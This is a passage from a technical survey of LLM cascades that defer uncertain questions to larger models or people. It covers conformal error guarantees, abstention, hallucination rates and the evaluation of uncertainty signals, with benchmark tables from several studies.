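For each of the n calibration questions, the system records the score of the right answer. It sorts these scores from low to high and takes the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff. A new question's prediction set contains every answer that scores at or below the cutoff. If the set holds exactly one answer, the cascade accepts it. Otherwise it defers to the next model, which repeats the procedure with its own cutoff. If the last model's set does not hold exactly one answer either, the cascade returns that model's most frequent answer.

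Suppose that on nine calibration questions the first model gave the right answer in 16, 16, 15, 14, 14, 12, 11, 8 and 3 of its 16 samples. With α = 0.2, the cutoff is the eighth score, 8/16, so an answer needs at least 8 samples to enter the set. In an example from Dou and colleagues, the samples on a new question split 10, 4, 1 and 1 between options A, B, C and D. Only A enters the set, so the cascade accepts it. With α = 0.1, the cutoff is the ninth score, 13/16, and an answer needs only 3 samples, so the set becomes {A, B} and the cascade defers. A stricter limit therefore produces larger sets and more deferrals.

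The guarantee holds because the score of the right answer to the new question is equally likely to take any of the ten positions among the nine calibration scores. It exceeds the eighth-lowest calibration score only if it lands in position nine or ten, which has a probability of 2/10, or α. Ties can only make the sets larger.

### The guarantee for the whole cascade

Let K be the number of models, ŷ the answer the cascade returns, y the right answer, and C the prediction set of the model at which the cascade stops. Dou and colleagues prove that

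Pr(ŷ ≠ y and C holds exactly one answer) ≤ Kα

The chance that the cascade accepts a single-answer set and is wrong is at most α times the number of models. If it accepts a wrong answer at a given model, that model's set must have left out the right answer, which happens with probability at most α. The cascade stops at only one model per question, so the bounds for each model add up. To limit accepted errors to at most 10% of all questions with two models, a designer can set α to 0.05 for each.

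Dou and colleagues also tighten the bound from Kα to α by assuming that each model's sets are as reliable on the questions where the cascade stops as they are overall, which the theory does not guarantee. They tested two-model cascades from four model families on 18 multiple-choice benchmarks. With α = 0.10, the final set missed the right answer more than 12% of the time in 7 of the 72 combinations of model family and benchmark, and 13.8% of the time in the worst. All 72 stayed within the proven limit of Kα = 20%, but the tighter bound seems to hold only approximately.

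The cascade also answers questions for which the last model's set holds several answers, and neither bound covers these. The results for two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, show how much this matters. The first two columns of figures use α = 0.10, and the last gives the cascade's lowest error rate across 15 settings.

| Benchmark | Accepted from first model | Final sets missing the right answer | Wrong answers, best setting |
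|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele (reading) | 95.6% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.6% | 12.4% | 10.6% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 31.3% | 8.7% | 24.9% |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 22.0% | 13.0% | 36.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 64.7% |

On GPQA-Diamond, the small model's median set contained all four options, and the cascade deferred every question. Every final set contained the right answer, so the guarantee held, but about 65% of the delivered answers were wrong.

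Dou and colleagues also compared Conformal Cascade's accuracy with that of cascades that use a hand-set threshold on the same 16 samples. Conformal Cascade was more accurate in 49 of the 72 combinations, tied in 6 and was less accurate in 17. Its accuracy ranged from 4.6 percentage points higher to 4.5 lower. They chose the best setting for each method on the test questions, so a user who must choose settings in advance should expect lower accuracy from either method.

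Some of the gains are also hard to explain. On MMLU-Pro, the Llama cascade beat the large model's majority vote by 3.8 points on the hardest questions. Better deferral cannot explain this gain, because the cascade deferred every question. The published rule should also match a majority vote except in ties, because the most frequent answer in a prediction set is always the most frequent answer overall.

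Sampling also makes the method expensive. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a three-model version on 300 MMLU questions. The cascade got 15.0% wrong, while a single call to the largest model got 11.7% wrong at about a seventh of the cost. The test used a very loose α of 0.45, so a stricter setting might make fewer errors but would also defer more questions.

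### Hypothesis tests in a telecom cascade

Hou and colleagues guarantee an error rate by testing thresholds instead of building sets. Their cascade has a small model at the edge of the network (Qwen2-1.5B), a larger one in the cloud (Qwen2-7B) and a human expert. It applies a knowledge test and a confidence test to each model. The knowledge test is based on how much the model's confidence varies between versions of the model or wordings of the prompt. If the edge model fails the knowledge test, the question goes to the cloud model. If it passes but lacks confidence, the question goes straight to the expert, because the question may be ambiguous. The expert also receives every question on which the cloud model fails either test.

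The method limits misalignment, which is the share of all questions on which the system's answer differs from the expert's. An answer from the expert therefore never counts as an error. For each pair of thresholds, the method starts from the hypothesis that the pair breaks the limit α, and keeps the pair only if the calibration questions give strong evidence against this. If the observed misalignment r on N calibration questions is below α, the evidence is

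p = exp(−2N(α − r)²)

This p-value bounds the chance of seeing misalignment this low if the pair really breaks the limit. Hou and colleagues arrange 500 pairs in five sequences, each running from the strictest confidence threshold to the loosest. Loosening this threshold sends fewer questions to the expert and can only raise misalignment, so the method stops a sequence at its first failure. This lets it divide the permitted 5% risk of a mistaken approval among five sequences instead of 500 pairs, so a pair passes if p is at most 0.01. With 100 questions and a limit of 30%, this allows at most 14 misaligned answers, while testing all 500 pairs separately would allow only 8. The method then picks the cheapest pair that passes.

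Hou and colleagues repeated the experiment 200 times on TeleQnA, a set of multiple-choice telecom questions. The tested thresholds kept misalignment within 30% with 95% confidence, as required, and cost less than sending every question to the expert. Ordinary tuning failed the requirement, as did each model alone. But when the limit was below the cloud model's error rate of about 30%, most questions went to the expert. The researchers also set the cost of an expert's answer at 10 and a cloud answer at 7, although the paper assumes that experts cost far more. The study is therefore better evidence for the method of setting thresholds than for the value of a second model.

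*Trust or Escalate* (2024), an earlier cascade, applies similar reasoning to models that grade other models' answers. It chooses which of these judges to rely on in each case, with a guarantee on how often its verdicts agree with people's.

### Guarantees and abstention

A method can limit the error rate among all questions or only among accepted answers, and the two rates can be very different. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a model accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two of them wrong. That is 2% of all questions but 20% of the accepted answers. Conformal Cascade limits the first rate, but someone who receives an answer would care more about the second.

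Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, limit the error rate among accepted answers in a two-model cascade that abstains when neither model is certain enough. A pair of thresholds qualifies if, on the calibration set,

number accepted ≥ (number accepted and wrong + 1) / α

The added 1 is a margin for the new question, whose answer nobody has checked. With α = 0.1, ten accepted answers are enough if none is wrong, and 50 are enough if at most four are wrong. The method picks the qualifying pair that accepts the most answers, and abstains on everything if no pair qualifies. In tests that included free-text answers, the error rate stayed below the limit wherever the limit was achievable. Because the system delivers only accepted answers, this guarantee doesn't have the gap found in Conformal Cascade.

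Sun and colleagues set a limit on errors across all questions, divide it among three models, and approve the cascade only if each model stays within its share. If a cascade is not approved, this shows which model exceeded its share. But on three benchmarks, the lowest limits the cascade could meet were 30%, 35% and 40%, while the largest model alone was wrong 8%, 12% and 25% of the time. With a limit of 45%, the approved cascade made more errors than the middle model alone on every benchmark and cost more. The guarantee also doesn't cover answers that the cascade returns after all three models have rejected the question, a gap that Sun and colleagues plan to close.

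Abstention can also come earlier in the cascade. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson give two thresholds to every model except the last, so that it defers when its confidence is low and abstains when its confidence is very low. They chose the thresholds on about 300 questions per benchmark to minimise a weighted sum of errors, cost and abstentions, but they give no formal guarantee.

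Early abstention reduced errors by 5.0% on average compared with abstention by the last model alone, from 13.7% to 13.0% of questions, but it raised abstentions by 4.1 points. Abstaining on that many extra questions at random would remove about as many errors, so the main benefit is the 13.0% saving in cost. The average changes in errors and abstentions depend heavily on XSum, a summarisation benchmark, where errors fell by 14.6% and abstentions rose by 11 points. On TriviaQA, early abstention made the weighted sum 2.0% worse.

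### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees apply to average error rates. If a system answers 900 general questions with 5% errors and 100 medical ones with 55% errors, it makes 100 errors in 1,000 and meets a 10% limit. Its medical users still get more wrong answers than right ones. This can happen when a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answers to specialist questions are correct. Dou and colleagues recommend calibrating separately for each group of users or questions in high-stakes work. This needs enough labelled questions from every group and doesn't guarantee anything about an individual question. Conformal Cascade's limit also applies to the average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a higher error rate. Hou and colleagues guard against this by requiring the limit to hold for at least 95% of calibration sets.

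The new questions must also resemble the calibration questions. When they don't, Hou and colleagues propose subtracting the total variation distance from the error limit. This distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event between the two distributions of questions. With a limit of 30% and a distance of 0.05, the thresholds must meet a limit of 25%. The designer has to know or estimate the distance, and a large one can reduce the limit to zero. Llama 3.1 8B's error rate was about 25 points higher on TruthfulQA than on ARC-Challenge, so this correction could not have preserved a limit of 20%. Dou and colleagues suggest recalibrating while the system is in use, which requires a continuing supply of checked answers.

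Agents, which carry out a task in many steps, pose a related problem because each step depends on the ones before it. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) describes a system that hands individual steps to a larger model. The system calibrates confidence only on average, and according to the paper, a conformal guarantee would require the steps to be exchangeable.

Open text is harder than multiple choice because it has no fixed list of answers from which to build a prediction set. Conformal Cascade would first have to group answers by meaning, which Dou and colleagues leave for future work. *LEC* needs only a judgement of whether each calibration answer is right, so its method extends to short free-text answers, but a long answer can mix true and false claims. For long answers, *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) scores each claim separately and sets a threshold from calibration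 texts with factuality labels. Someone has to produce those labels, and errors in them would weaken the guarantee.

A system can meet any error limit by accepting almost nothing. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral* treats this as a useful warning that a model should not act alone. It tested 11 small models on two benchmarks, with 200 calibration questions for each, and deferred questions went to a person. With a limit of 20% wrong among accepted answers, only 3 of the 22 model-benchmark pairs received an approved threshold, and with a limit of 10% none did. Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on only 8% of the ARC-Challenge test questions, so its failure at 10% came from too little calibration data. For cascades that defer to a larger model, Dou and colleagues recommend first checking the acceptance rate on the calibration set. If the larger model costs 2.7 times as much per sample and the first model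 would keep less than 37% of the questions, sending everything to the larger model is cheaper.

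## Experiments on short questions with a stronger target model

Most researchers who test cascades measure the accuracy they can achieve within a given budget. Bouchard did this with eight models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on five benchmarks: TriviaQA and SimpleQA (short factual questions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), MATH (mathematics problems) and LiveCodeBench (programming tasks). Bouchard set 500 budgets per benchmark, ranging from the cost of the cheapest model to that of the most accurate. For each budget, Bouchard used half of the questions to find the most accurate single model and the most accurate two-model cascade within that budget, then measured the accuracy of both on the other half. Bouchard repeated this for 50 random splits.

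The experiment tested nine deferral scores, five based on token probabilities and four from trained scorers. With every score and on every benchmark, the two-model cascades were more accurate on average than the best single model within the budget.

| Benchmark | Cheapest model right | Most accurate model right | Cascade's gain over best affordable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 4.4% | 38.2% (GPT-4o) | 6.2 to 8.2 points |
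| TriviaQA | 57.9% | 83.0% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 5.3 to 7.2 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.9% | 70.0% (GPT-oss-20B) | 4.7 to 7.3 points |
| MMLU | 55.4% | 84.3% (GPT-oss-20B) | 2.3 to 3.9 points |
| MATH | 14.5% | 81.8% (DeepSeek-V3) | 2.1 to 3.5 points |

The gains are averages over budgets, and all but the largest budget are too small to run the most accurate model on every question. The gains therefore don't show that a cascade makes fewer errors than its strongest model alone. They are also weak evidence about hallucination on SimpleQA, because Bouchard merges two of the benchmark's three grades, counting both abstentions and false answers as not right.

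GPT-oss-20B was the most accurate model on MMLU and LiveCodeBench, though it costs a fiftieth as much per token as GPT-4o. A designer who uses price to pick the most accurate target model can therefore pick the wrong one.

### How much of the gain comes from the signal

Part of the cascades' gain at a fixed budget comes from spending more of that budget, regardless of uncertainty. In Bouchard's data, Llama 3.1 8B costs $7 per million SimpleQA questions and GPT-4o costs $356. If these were the only models available and the budget were $200 per million questions, the best affordable single model would be Llama, which gets 4.4% right. A cascade could spend the remaining $193 on sending 54% of the questions to GPT-4o, and it would get about 23% right even if it picked them at random. The other six models narrow this gap but don't close it. With one of the token-probability scores, the cascades'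 extra spending on SimpleQA averaged 60% of the budget.

Bouchard also measured how well each score finds the errors that the next model would correct. On SimpleQA the AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.53, which is about chance, while on TriviaQA most scores reached 0.73 or more. A score can still be useful if it keeps right answers that the next model would get wrong. But the largest gain in the table is on the benchmark where the scores were worst at finding correctable errors, which suggests that much of that gain came from spending money that the single models left unused.

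Simulations support this reading. Bouchard replaced the real scores, which had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.80 for the current model's errors, with artificial ones that had an AUROC of 0.9. Some of the artificial scores depended only on whether the current model was right, while others also depended on how many of the other seven models got the question wrong, a measure of shared difficulty. The table gives the two-model cascades' gain over random deferral, averaged over all deferral rates.

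| Content of the simulated score | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Current model's correctness only | 4.4 points | 3.5 points |
| Correctness and shared difficulty, equally weighted | 2.9 points | 0.7 points |
| As much shared difficulty as an AUROC of 0.9 allows | 2.0 points | −1.6 points |

The AUROC formula predicts this pattern. Two-model cascades using the scores in the last row still outperformed the best single model within the budget on every benchmark, including SimpleQA, where the score was worse than random deferral. Outperforming a single model at a fixed budget is therefore weak evidence that an uncertainty signal works.

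Cascades of more than two models hardly helped. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model did not raise average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. The search often chose three-model cascades because they did better on the questions used for tuning, but this advantage rarely held on new questions. When Bouchard tuned and tested on the same questions, which hides any overfitting, a third model still added at most 0.9 points at any budget. With simulated scores that reflected only the current model's correctness, a third model added between 0.4 and 1.1 points on four of the five benchmarks, but this gain disappeared once the scores reflected difficulty shared across models.

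### Agreement among several small models

*Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith, 2025) replaces the single first model with a group of small ones. Each model answers the question, and the system finds the answer with the highest average similarity to the others. If that similarity is above a threshold, the system returns the answer. Otherwise it calls the target model, Llama 3.1 70B. The method doesn't need token probabilities, so it also works with commercial models that hide them.

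The results depend on whether the model is given a passage containing the answer, as in SQuAD, or must answer from memory, as in TriviaQA. The table gives each cascade's accuracy when it may use 40% of the computation the target model would need to answer every question.

| System | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among three small models | 84.3% | 75.0% |
| Token probabilities of one small model | 82.3% | 77.6% |
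| Target model alone | 82.7% | 80.7% |

On SQuAD, the agreement cascade beat the target model it defers to. On TriviaQA, which is closer to situations where people worry about hallucination, it did worse than a simpler cascade and scored 5.7 points below the target.

One reason is the computation needed to run several models. On TriviaQA, the three small models had 8, 7 and 3 billion parameters. Running all of them takes about a quarter of the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model, which leaves enough to defer only about 14% of the questions. A cascade with a single 8-billion-parameter model can defer about 29%. On SQuAD, two of the three models had only about a billion parameters, so measuring agreement took much less computation. Computation does not explain everything, because agreement was still marginally behind token probabilities on TriviaQA (77.2% against 77.4%) when averaged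 over all deferral rates, regardless of the computation each required. Small models that answer from memory can also agree on the same mistake.

On SQuAD, the agreement cascade averaged 83.5% over all deferral rates, against 80.5% for random deferral from the best small model. The difference reflects both how the cascade chooses which questions to defer and the fact that the group gives it several answers to choose from. Soiffer and colleagues selected the best-performing combination of models for each task, so the figures may somewhat overstate the cascade's performance.

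### False answers before and after deferral

In *Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference*, Chen, Chen and Yen (2026) report the share of false answers from each model alone and from the cascade, which most studies of cascades leave out. They tested Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters (3B, 8B and 70B below). Their system defers if either of two signals is too low. One comes from a trained scorer that reads the model's internal activations, and the other is the probability that the model assigns to its answer.

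On MMLU, where every answer is either right or wrong, deferral worked well. The 8B model got 29.8% of questions wrong and the 70B model got 16.4% wrong. A cascade of the two deferred 58% of the questions and got 16.8% wrong, which was not statistically significantly different from the 70B model. Deferring 58% at random would have left about 22% wrong, so the signals accounted for about two fifths of the reduction in errors, and the larger model's strength accounted for the rest.

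Chen, Chen and Yen report a 36% saving in computation, but for each question they count only the computation of the model that gives the final answer. Including the 8B model's work on the deferred questions lowers the saving to about 30%.

The experiment most relevant to hallucination used PopQA, a set of open questions about people, places and works. Chen, Chen and Yen judged each response with a system that searches the web. They counted a response as a hallucination only if it was factually wrong, so "I don't know" and requests for clarification did not count. The last column below covers responses that were neither right nor false, most of which should be of these two kinds.

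| System | Right | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B alone | 26.9% | 41.7% | 31.4% |
| 8B alone | 33.9% | 46.8% | 19.3% |
| 70B alone | 65.9% | 32.1% | 2.1% |
| 3B, deferring to 8B | 33.2% | 49.2% | 17.6% |
| 3B, deferring to 70B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 3.2% |
| 8B, deferring to 70B | 64.6% | 34.2% | 1.2% |
| 3B, then 8B, then 70B | 60.8% | 36.0% | 3.2% |

Deferring from the 8B to the 70B model lowered the overall hallucination rate from 46.8% to 34.2%, and deferring from the 3B to the 70B model lowered it from 41.7% to 35.5%. Neither cascade did as well as the 70B model alone.

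Deferring from the 3B to the 8B model raised the false-answer rate from 41.7% to 49.2%, but also raised accuracy by 6 points. The 8B model is more accurate than the 3B model but abstains less often, and it gave false answers to many questions that the 3B model had declined. The cascade also gave more false answers than the 8B model alone, because the 3B model made more errors on the questions it kept than the 8B model would have.

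The conditional hallucination rate instead rises from 71% for the 8B model alone to 97% for the cascade from 8B to 70B, because hardly any abstentions are left.

Almost all of the reduction in false answers on PopQA seems to come from using a better model on most questions, judging by a rough comparison with random deferral. The cascade from 8B to 70B cost only 7% less than the 70B model alone, which implies that it deferred between 80% and 90% of the questions. Deferring that many at random would have produced false answers on about 34% to 35% of questions, and the cascade produced them on 34.2%. By the same estimate, the cascade from 3B to 70B gave slightly more false answers than random deferral would have.

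The cascade from 8B to 70B did better than random deferral on accuracy, getting 64.6% right when random deferral would have got about 60% to 63%. The deferral signal may explain why the results for accuracy and hallucination differ. Open questions have no options whose probabilities the system could compare, so Chen, Chen and Yen told the models to begin each reply with the word "Answer" and used the probability of that word as the signal. They had noticed that models often depart from the required format when they are unsure. This signal should be good at detecting replies in which the model declines to answer, but deferring those replies only adds right answers and cannot remove false ones. A signal that detected confident errors might have reduced hallucination more.

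The grading method affects the results as much as the deferral method does. The 70B model scored 47.7% when the researchers compared its answers with the reference answers word for word, and 66.1% when they graded its answers using the web search. The measured accuracy of the 8B model with web search also differs by 1.3 points between two of the paper's tables, so a gap of a point or two between systems on PopQA is weak evidence that one is better. The researchers ran each system only once. Pishehvar and colleagues also tested escalation signals on PopQA, among other benchmarks, with other models.

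When the questions are too hard for the first model, the cascade defers nearly all of them to the target model. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, the trained scorer left only 21 of 448 to the 8B model, which got 14 of them right. The cascade answered 51.8% of all questions correctly, compared with 52.2% for the 70B model alone, and saved 4% of the computation.

If the two models are close in strength, the cascade can match its target at a much lower deferral rate. Chen, Chen and Yen also deferred from the 70B model to GPT-4o on MMLU. The cascade got 13.2% of questions wrong and GPT-4o alone got 13.6% wrong, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-4o produced 60% fewer tokens in the cascade, which lowers cost without measurably reducing errors.

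### Abstention as the signal to defer

If the first model said "I don't know" at the right moments, a separate uncertainty signal would be unnecessary. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) first tested whether instructions alone can produce this behaviour. They told 11 leading models of 2025 that the penalty for a wrong answer would be up to 100 times the reward for a right one, and that abstaining would carry no penalty. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. When a target model of this kind would make the same error as the first model, a prompt asking for caution will rarely make it abstain instead.

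Mohamadi and colleagues therefore trained small models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. A model that maximises this reward follows Chow's rule, answering only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for λ = 10. On the harder problems of the MATH benchmark, the version trained with λ = 0 answered 11.4% of problems wrongly and almost never abstained. The version with λ = 10 answered 2.75% wrongly and abstained on 34%.

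They then built a cascade from versions of the same model, ordered from the most cautious to the least. When one version abstained, the problem went to the next, and the last version was trained without any penalty for errors. The cascade got 90.0% of the MATH problems right, close to the accuracy of a majority vote over 16 samples, with an average of 1.58 calls per problem.

Deferral recovered correct answers that abstention had given up, but it also brought back most of the errors. The last version almost always answers, so nearly all of the remaining 10% must be wrong answers. That is slightly fewer than the 11.4% the last version gives alone, but more than three times as many as the most cautious version gives alone. On logic puzzles, the cascade was right on 88.1%, which leaves up to 11.9% wrong, while the cautious versions alone were wrong on less than 2%.

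These experiments isolate the effect of caution, because every version has the same size and none is a stronger model in the usual sense. They also use reasoning problems, where a model can gain more from a second attempt than it can when it lacks a fact. When the version trained with λ = 1 abstained on a logic puzzle and the system asked it again, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%.

Fanconi and van der Schaar tested their cascade of a small model, a large model and a person with Llama 1B and Llama 8B on questions from two school science tests and two medical exams. They first measured the accuracy gained per unit of cost and compared it with the straight line between the two models, which a random split of questions would achieve. The table shows the difference from that line, with standard errors, when a model scores the small model's answer by its probabilities of "yes" and "no".

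| Questions | Small model checks its own answer | Large model checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | −4% ± 17 | +118% ± 16 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | −5% ± 12 | +38% ± 14 |
| MedQA (medicine) | −14% ± 9 | +6% ± 10 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | −5% ± 9 | −4% ± 9 |

Deferring based on the small model's assessment of its own answers worked no better than deferring at random. Using the large target model's assessment of those answers helped a good deal on school science, so such a check can make a cascade cheaper on easy questions. It gave no measurable benefit on medical questions, where errors would be most serious.

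The complete system, with abstention, adjusts its thresholds each time a person supplies the right answer. Over 1,000 questions, it had a lower total penalty than either model used alone with abstention on three of the four tests, but not on MedQA. The penalty adds up errors, cost and abstentions, so a lower total need not mean fewer false answers. Fanconi and van der Schaar define it so that an error adds 1 and an abstention adds 0.1. Their training formula, however, starts from one minus the share of right answers, so it counts every abstention as a full error and then adds the 0.1. The system would do better to guess under that formula, even though the first definition rewards it for handing over doubtful questions.

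*Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* counts errors and abstentions separately, and its error rate on short questions is the overall hallucination rate. But the paper compares two kinds of cascade, so its results don't show how many of the first model's errors deferral removes.

### Detecting hallucinations is not the same as removing them

Nandakishor (2025), in *Confidence-Aware Routing for Large Language Model Reliability Enhancement*, explicitly presents routing as a way to reduce hallucination. The system computes a confidence score from the internal activations of SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model, before that model answers. SmolLM2 answers questions that score at least 0.75. Questions that score between 0.55 and 0.75 go to retrieval, those between 0.35 and 0.55 to a larger model, and those below 0.35 to a person.

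The system detected 74% of hallucinations, compared with 42% for a baseline, and wrongly flagged 9% of correct answers, compared with 15%. It cost 1.6 times as much as the baseline. The 40% saving the paper claims is relative to methods that check answers after generating them.

None of these figures measures how often users receive false answers. Suppose that the small model would hallucinate on 400 of 1,000 questions. A detector that catches 74% of these would flag 296. The system could then correct anywhere from none to all 296 of them, depending on how well the larger model, the retrieval system and the person answered. Nandakishor does not report a hallucination rate for the final answers or name the larger model, so readers cannot tell where in this range the effect falls.

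There are also reasons to doubt the detection rate. The scorer was trained on only 72 examples, which Nandakishor sorted into high, medium and low confidence. The low-confidence examples included requests for personal information and questions about the future. It is much easier to tell that a language model cannot give a stranger's correct email address than to tell which of two plausible dates it has got wrong. The paper also reports a detection rate of 0.74 in its main results but a recall of 0.80 for the same system in a later table, although by its own definition the two should be equal.

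*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a cascade that uses deferral between hallucination detectors. Each detector decides whether a text contains a hallucination and passes the cases it is least sure of to another detector. For three types of hallucination, balanced accuracy was highest when the first detector passed on 20% to 30% of cases, and it eventually fell at higher rates. For another type, every tested rate of deferral gave lower accuracy than the strongest detector alone. The peak accuracies are biased upward because the same cases were used to choose the rates and to evaluate them.

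### Pooling answers instead of deferring

Several models can also answer every question together. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) drew teams from 15 models with 6 to 141 billion parameters. Each team produces about 40 answers per question, divided equally among its members. The system returns the most common answer and measures uncertainty by the semantic entropy of all the team's answers. This can catch an error that one model makes consistently if the others disagree.

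Till and colleagues compared each team with its members, giving every member the full number of samples and its own majority vote. They tested 586 teams of strong, similarly capable models on 11 sets of questions covering reasoning, general knowledge and common misconceptions. On average, the teams were 1.33% more accurate than their best member, or about one percentage point for a model that gets 80% right. They were 3.7% more accurate than their median member. Most teams (92%) beat their best member, which designers often cannot identify in advance. The AUROC of the teams' uncertainty signal was also 1.8% higher than the best member's.

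The paper treats higher accuracy as evidence of fewer hallucinations. This is reasonable when models must always answer, as in the multiple-choice questions that make up most of the tests, but it doesn't account for cases where a model would otherwise have abstained.

Deferral makes better use of one model that is much stronger than the rest, because a cascade uses the target model's answer to every deferred question. With pooling, several models that make the same mistake can outvote one that answers correctly, and Till and colleagues found that gains were less reliable when the members differed widely in ability. Pooling suits models that are about equally good, because there is no obvious target to defer to and a vote can correct errors specific to one model. However, it requires every model to answer every question, usually several times.

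### What the studies measured

Among these experiments, only the one on PopQA separates false answers from abstentions both before and after deferral to a stronger model. The MMLU results are also informative because every answer is either right or wrong, but a model guessing among four options behaves differently from one that can invent a name or date.

| Study | Quantity measured | Compared with | Evidence on false answers |
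|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Chen and Yen, PopQA | False answers among all questions | Each model alone | Direct: 46.8% to 34.2% (8B to 70B), but 41.7% to 49.2% (3B to 8B) |
| Chen, Chen and Yen, MMLU | Accuracy, multiple choice | Each model alone | Close: errors fell from 29.8% to 16.8%; target alone 16.4% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, MATH | Accuracy of the cascade, errors of each version | Each version alone, majority vote | Partial: up to 10% wrong, against 11.4% for the last version and 2.75% for the most cautious |
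| *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* | Wrong answers among all questions, cost, abstentions | Cascade that abstains only at the end | Partial: no comparison with the first model |
| Bouchard | Accuracy | Best single model within the budget | Indirect: abstentions count as errors |
| Soiffer and colleagues | Accuracy at 40% of the target's computation | Token-probability cascade, target alone | Indirect: worse than the target on TriviaQA |
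| Till and colleagues | Accuracy of a vote | Each member with as many samples | Indirect: no deferral |
| Fanconi and van der Schaar | Accuracy per unit of cost; combined penalty | Random split; each model alone | Indirect: errors not reported separately |
| Nandakishor | Hallucinations flagged | Baseline, retrieval, repeated sampling | None for the final answers |

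## Tests of whether the uncertainty signal adds information

If the target model is better on average, a cascade becomes more accurate as it defers more questions, even when it picks them at random. An uncertainty signal can also seem to detect errors when it only detects hard questions, which may be easy to recognise from their wording. Pishehvar and colleagues found that several of their own positive results were artefacts, and they recommend controls for both problems.

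One test of semantic entropy changed the usual method by reducing each sample to its final answer before grouping the samples by meaning. Without this step, samples that all named Canberra as Australia's capital but added different invented details fell into separate groups, and the entropy came close to its maximum.

### Random deferral and visible difficulty

One test of an uncertainty signal is to compare its cascade with one that defers the same number of questions at random. The two cost the same, so any difference in accuracy comes from the choice of questions. Pishehvar and colleagues averaged 20 random sets at each deferral rate. A signal can pass this test and still be unnecessary, as it was on their 96 synthetic arithmetic problems. The small Gemma 3 model got about 38% of them right and the large one 66%. Semantic entropy detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830,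 and at the best deferral rate the cascade was 7 percentage points more accurate than with random deferral.

A simple rule detected errors as well as semantic entropy, which required ten samples per problem and comparisons between them. The rule multiplied the number of digits by the number of operations, both of which a short program can read from the question, and its AUROC was 0.839. When the researchers repeated the run on the same problems, semantic entropy scored 0.867 and the rule 0.830. The new samples alone changed semantic entropy's score by 0.037, so the researchers treat differences below about 0.04 as noise. Semantic entropy scored slightly higher at predicting which errors the large model would correct (0.61 and 0.67, against 0.56 for the rule both times), but the margins of error were too wide to establish a difference.

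The signal passed the same controls on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The first model was Gemma 3 1B and the target was Gemma 3 12B. The table gives each score's AUROC for predicting three outcomes on 250 questions.

| Score | First model is wrong | Deferring fixes the answer | Target model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.871 | 0.734 | 0.639 |
| Token probabilities | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.490 |
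| Steps in the reference solution | 0.649 | 0.522 | 0.633 |

The last row is the difficulty baseline. No real system could use it, because counting the steps requires the solution, which semantic entropy doesn't have access to. Even with this advantage, it is a rather weak control, since the number of steps is only a rough measure of difficulty. A more practical method looks up similar questions among 150 that both models had already answered and predicts the outcome from those. Its AUROC for the first model's errors was 0.607, compared with 0.872 for semantic entropy on the same 100 questions. This suggests that on GSM8K, disagreement among samples carries information about the particular question. The result held in a second set of 150 questions, with an AUROC of 0.863.

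The lookup method had seemed much better on synthetic arithmetic, where it predicted the large model's successes with an AUROC of 0.908. On GSM8K the AUROC fell to 0.518, a drop Pishehvar and colleagues had predicted before running the test. Arithmetic problems with similar text are similarly difficult, so a problem's neighbours indicated its difficulty. The rank correlation between a problem's difficulty and that of its neighbours was 0.98 on the arithmetic problems but only 0.23 on GSM8K.

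### Detecting errors and correcting them

Semantic entropy was better at predicting whether the first model was wrong (0.871) than whether deferring would fix the answer (0.734), because the first model's sampled answers vary just as much on questions the target model also gets wrong as on questions where deferring would help.

The GSM8K cascade deferred 56% of questions and got 52.8% of all questions right. Deferring the same share at random got 43.5% right, compared with 48.4% for the target model alone and 37.2% for the first model alone.

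| Which model was right | Deferred | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target model | 45 | 5 |
| Only the first model | 6 | 16 |
| Both | 13 | 58 |
| Neither | 77 | 30 |

Deferral corrected 45 wrong answers and replaced 6 correct answers with wrong ones. More than half of the calls to the target model were for questions that neither model got right. The cascade got more questions right than the target model alone because it kept the first model's answers to 16 questions that only the first model got right, and to only 5 that only the target model got right.

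Bouchard's formula for the average gain over random deferral agrees well with these results. With the AUROCs above, it gives 0.234 × 0.371 − 0.250 × 0.139 = 0.052, or about 5 percentage points averaged over all deferral rates. The measured gain peaked at 9.3 points at a deferral rate of 56% and fell towards zero as the rate approached 0% or 100%.

The advantage over the target model is less certain than the advantage over random deferral. It is 11 questions out of 250, at the best of several deferral rates tried on those same questions. With fresh samples, a nearly identical cascade got 51.2% right. The first model's answer was also the most common of its ten samples, while the target model answered only once. Voting alone raised the first model's accuracy from 31.2% with three samples to 39.2% with ten. The target model's 48.4% is also low for school mathematics, perhaps partly because the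 limit of 256 tokens per answer can cut off a solution before the final number.

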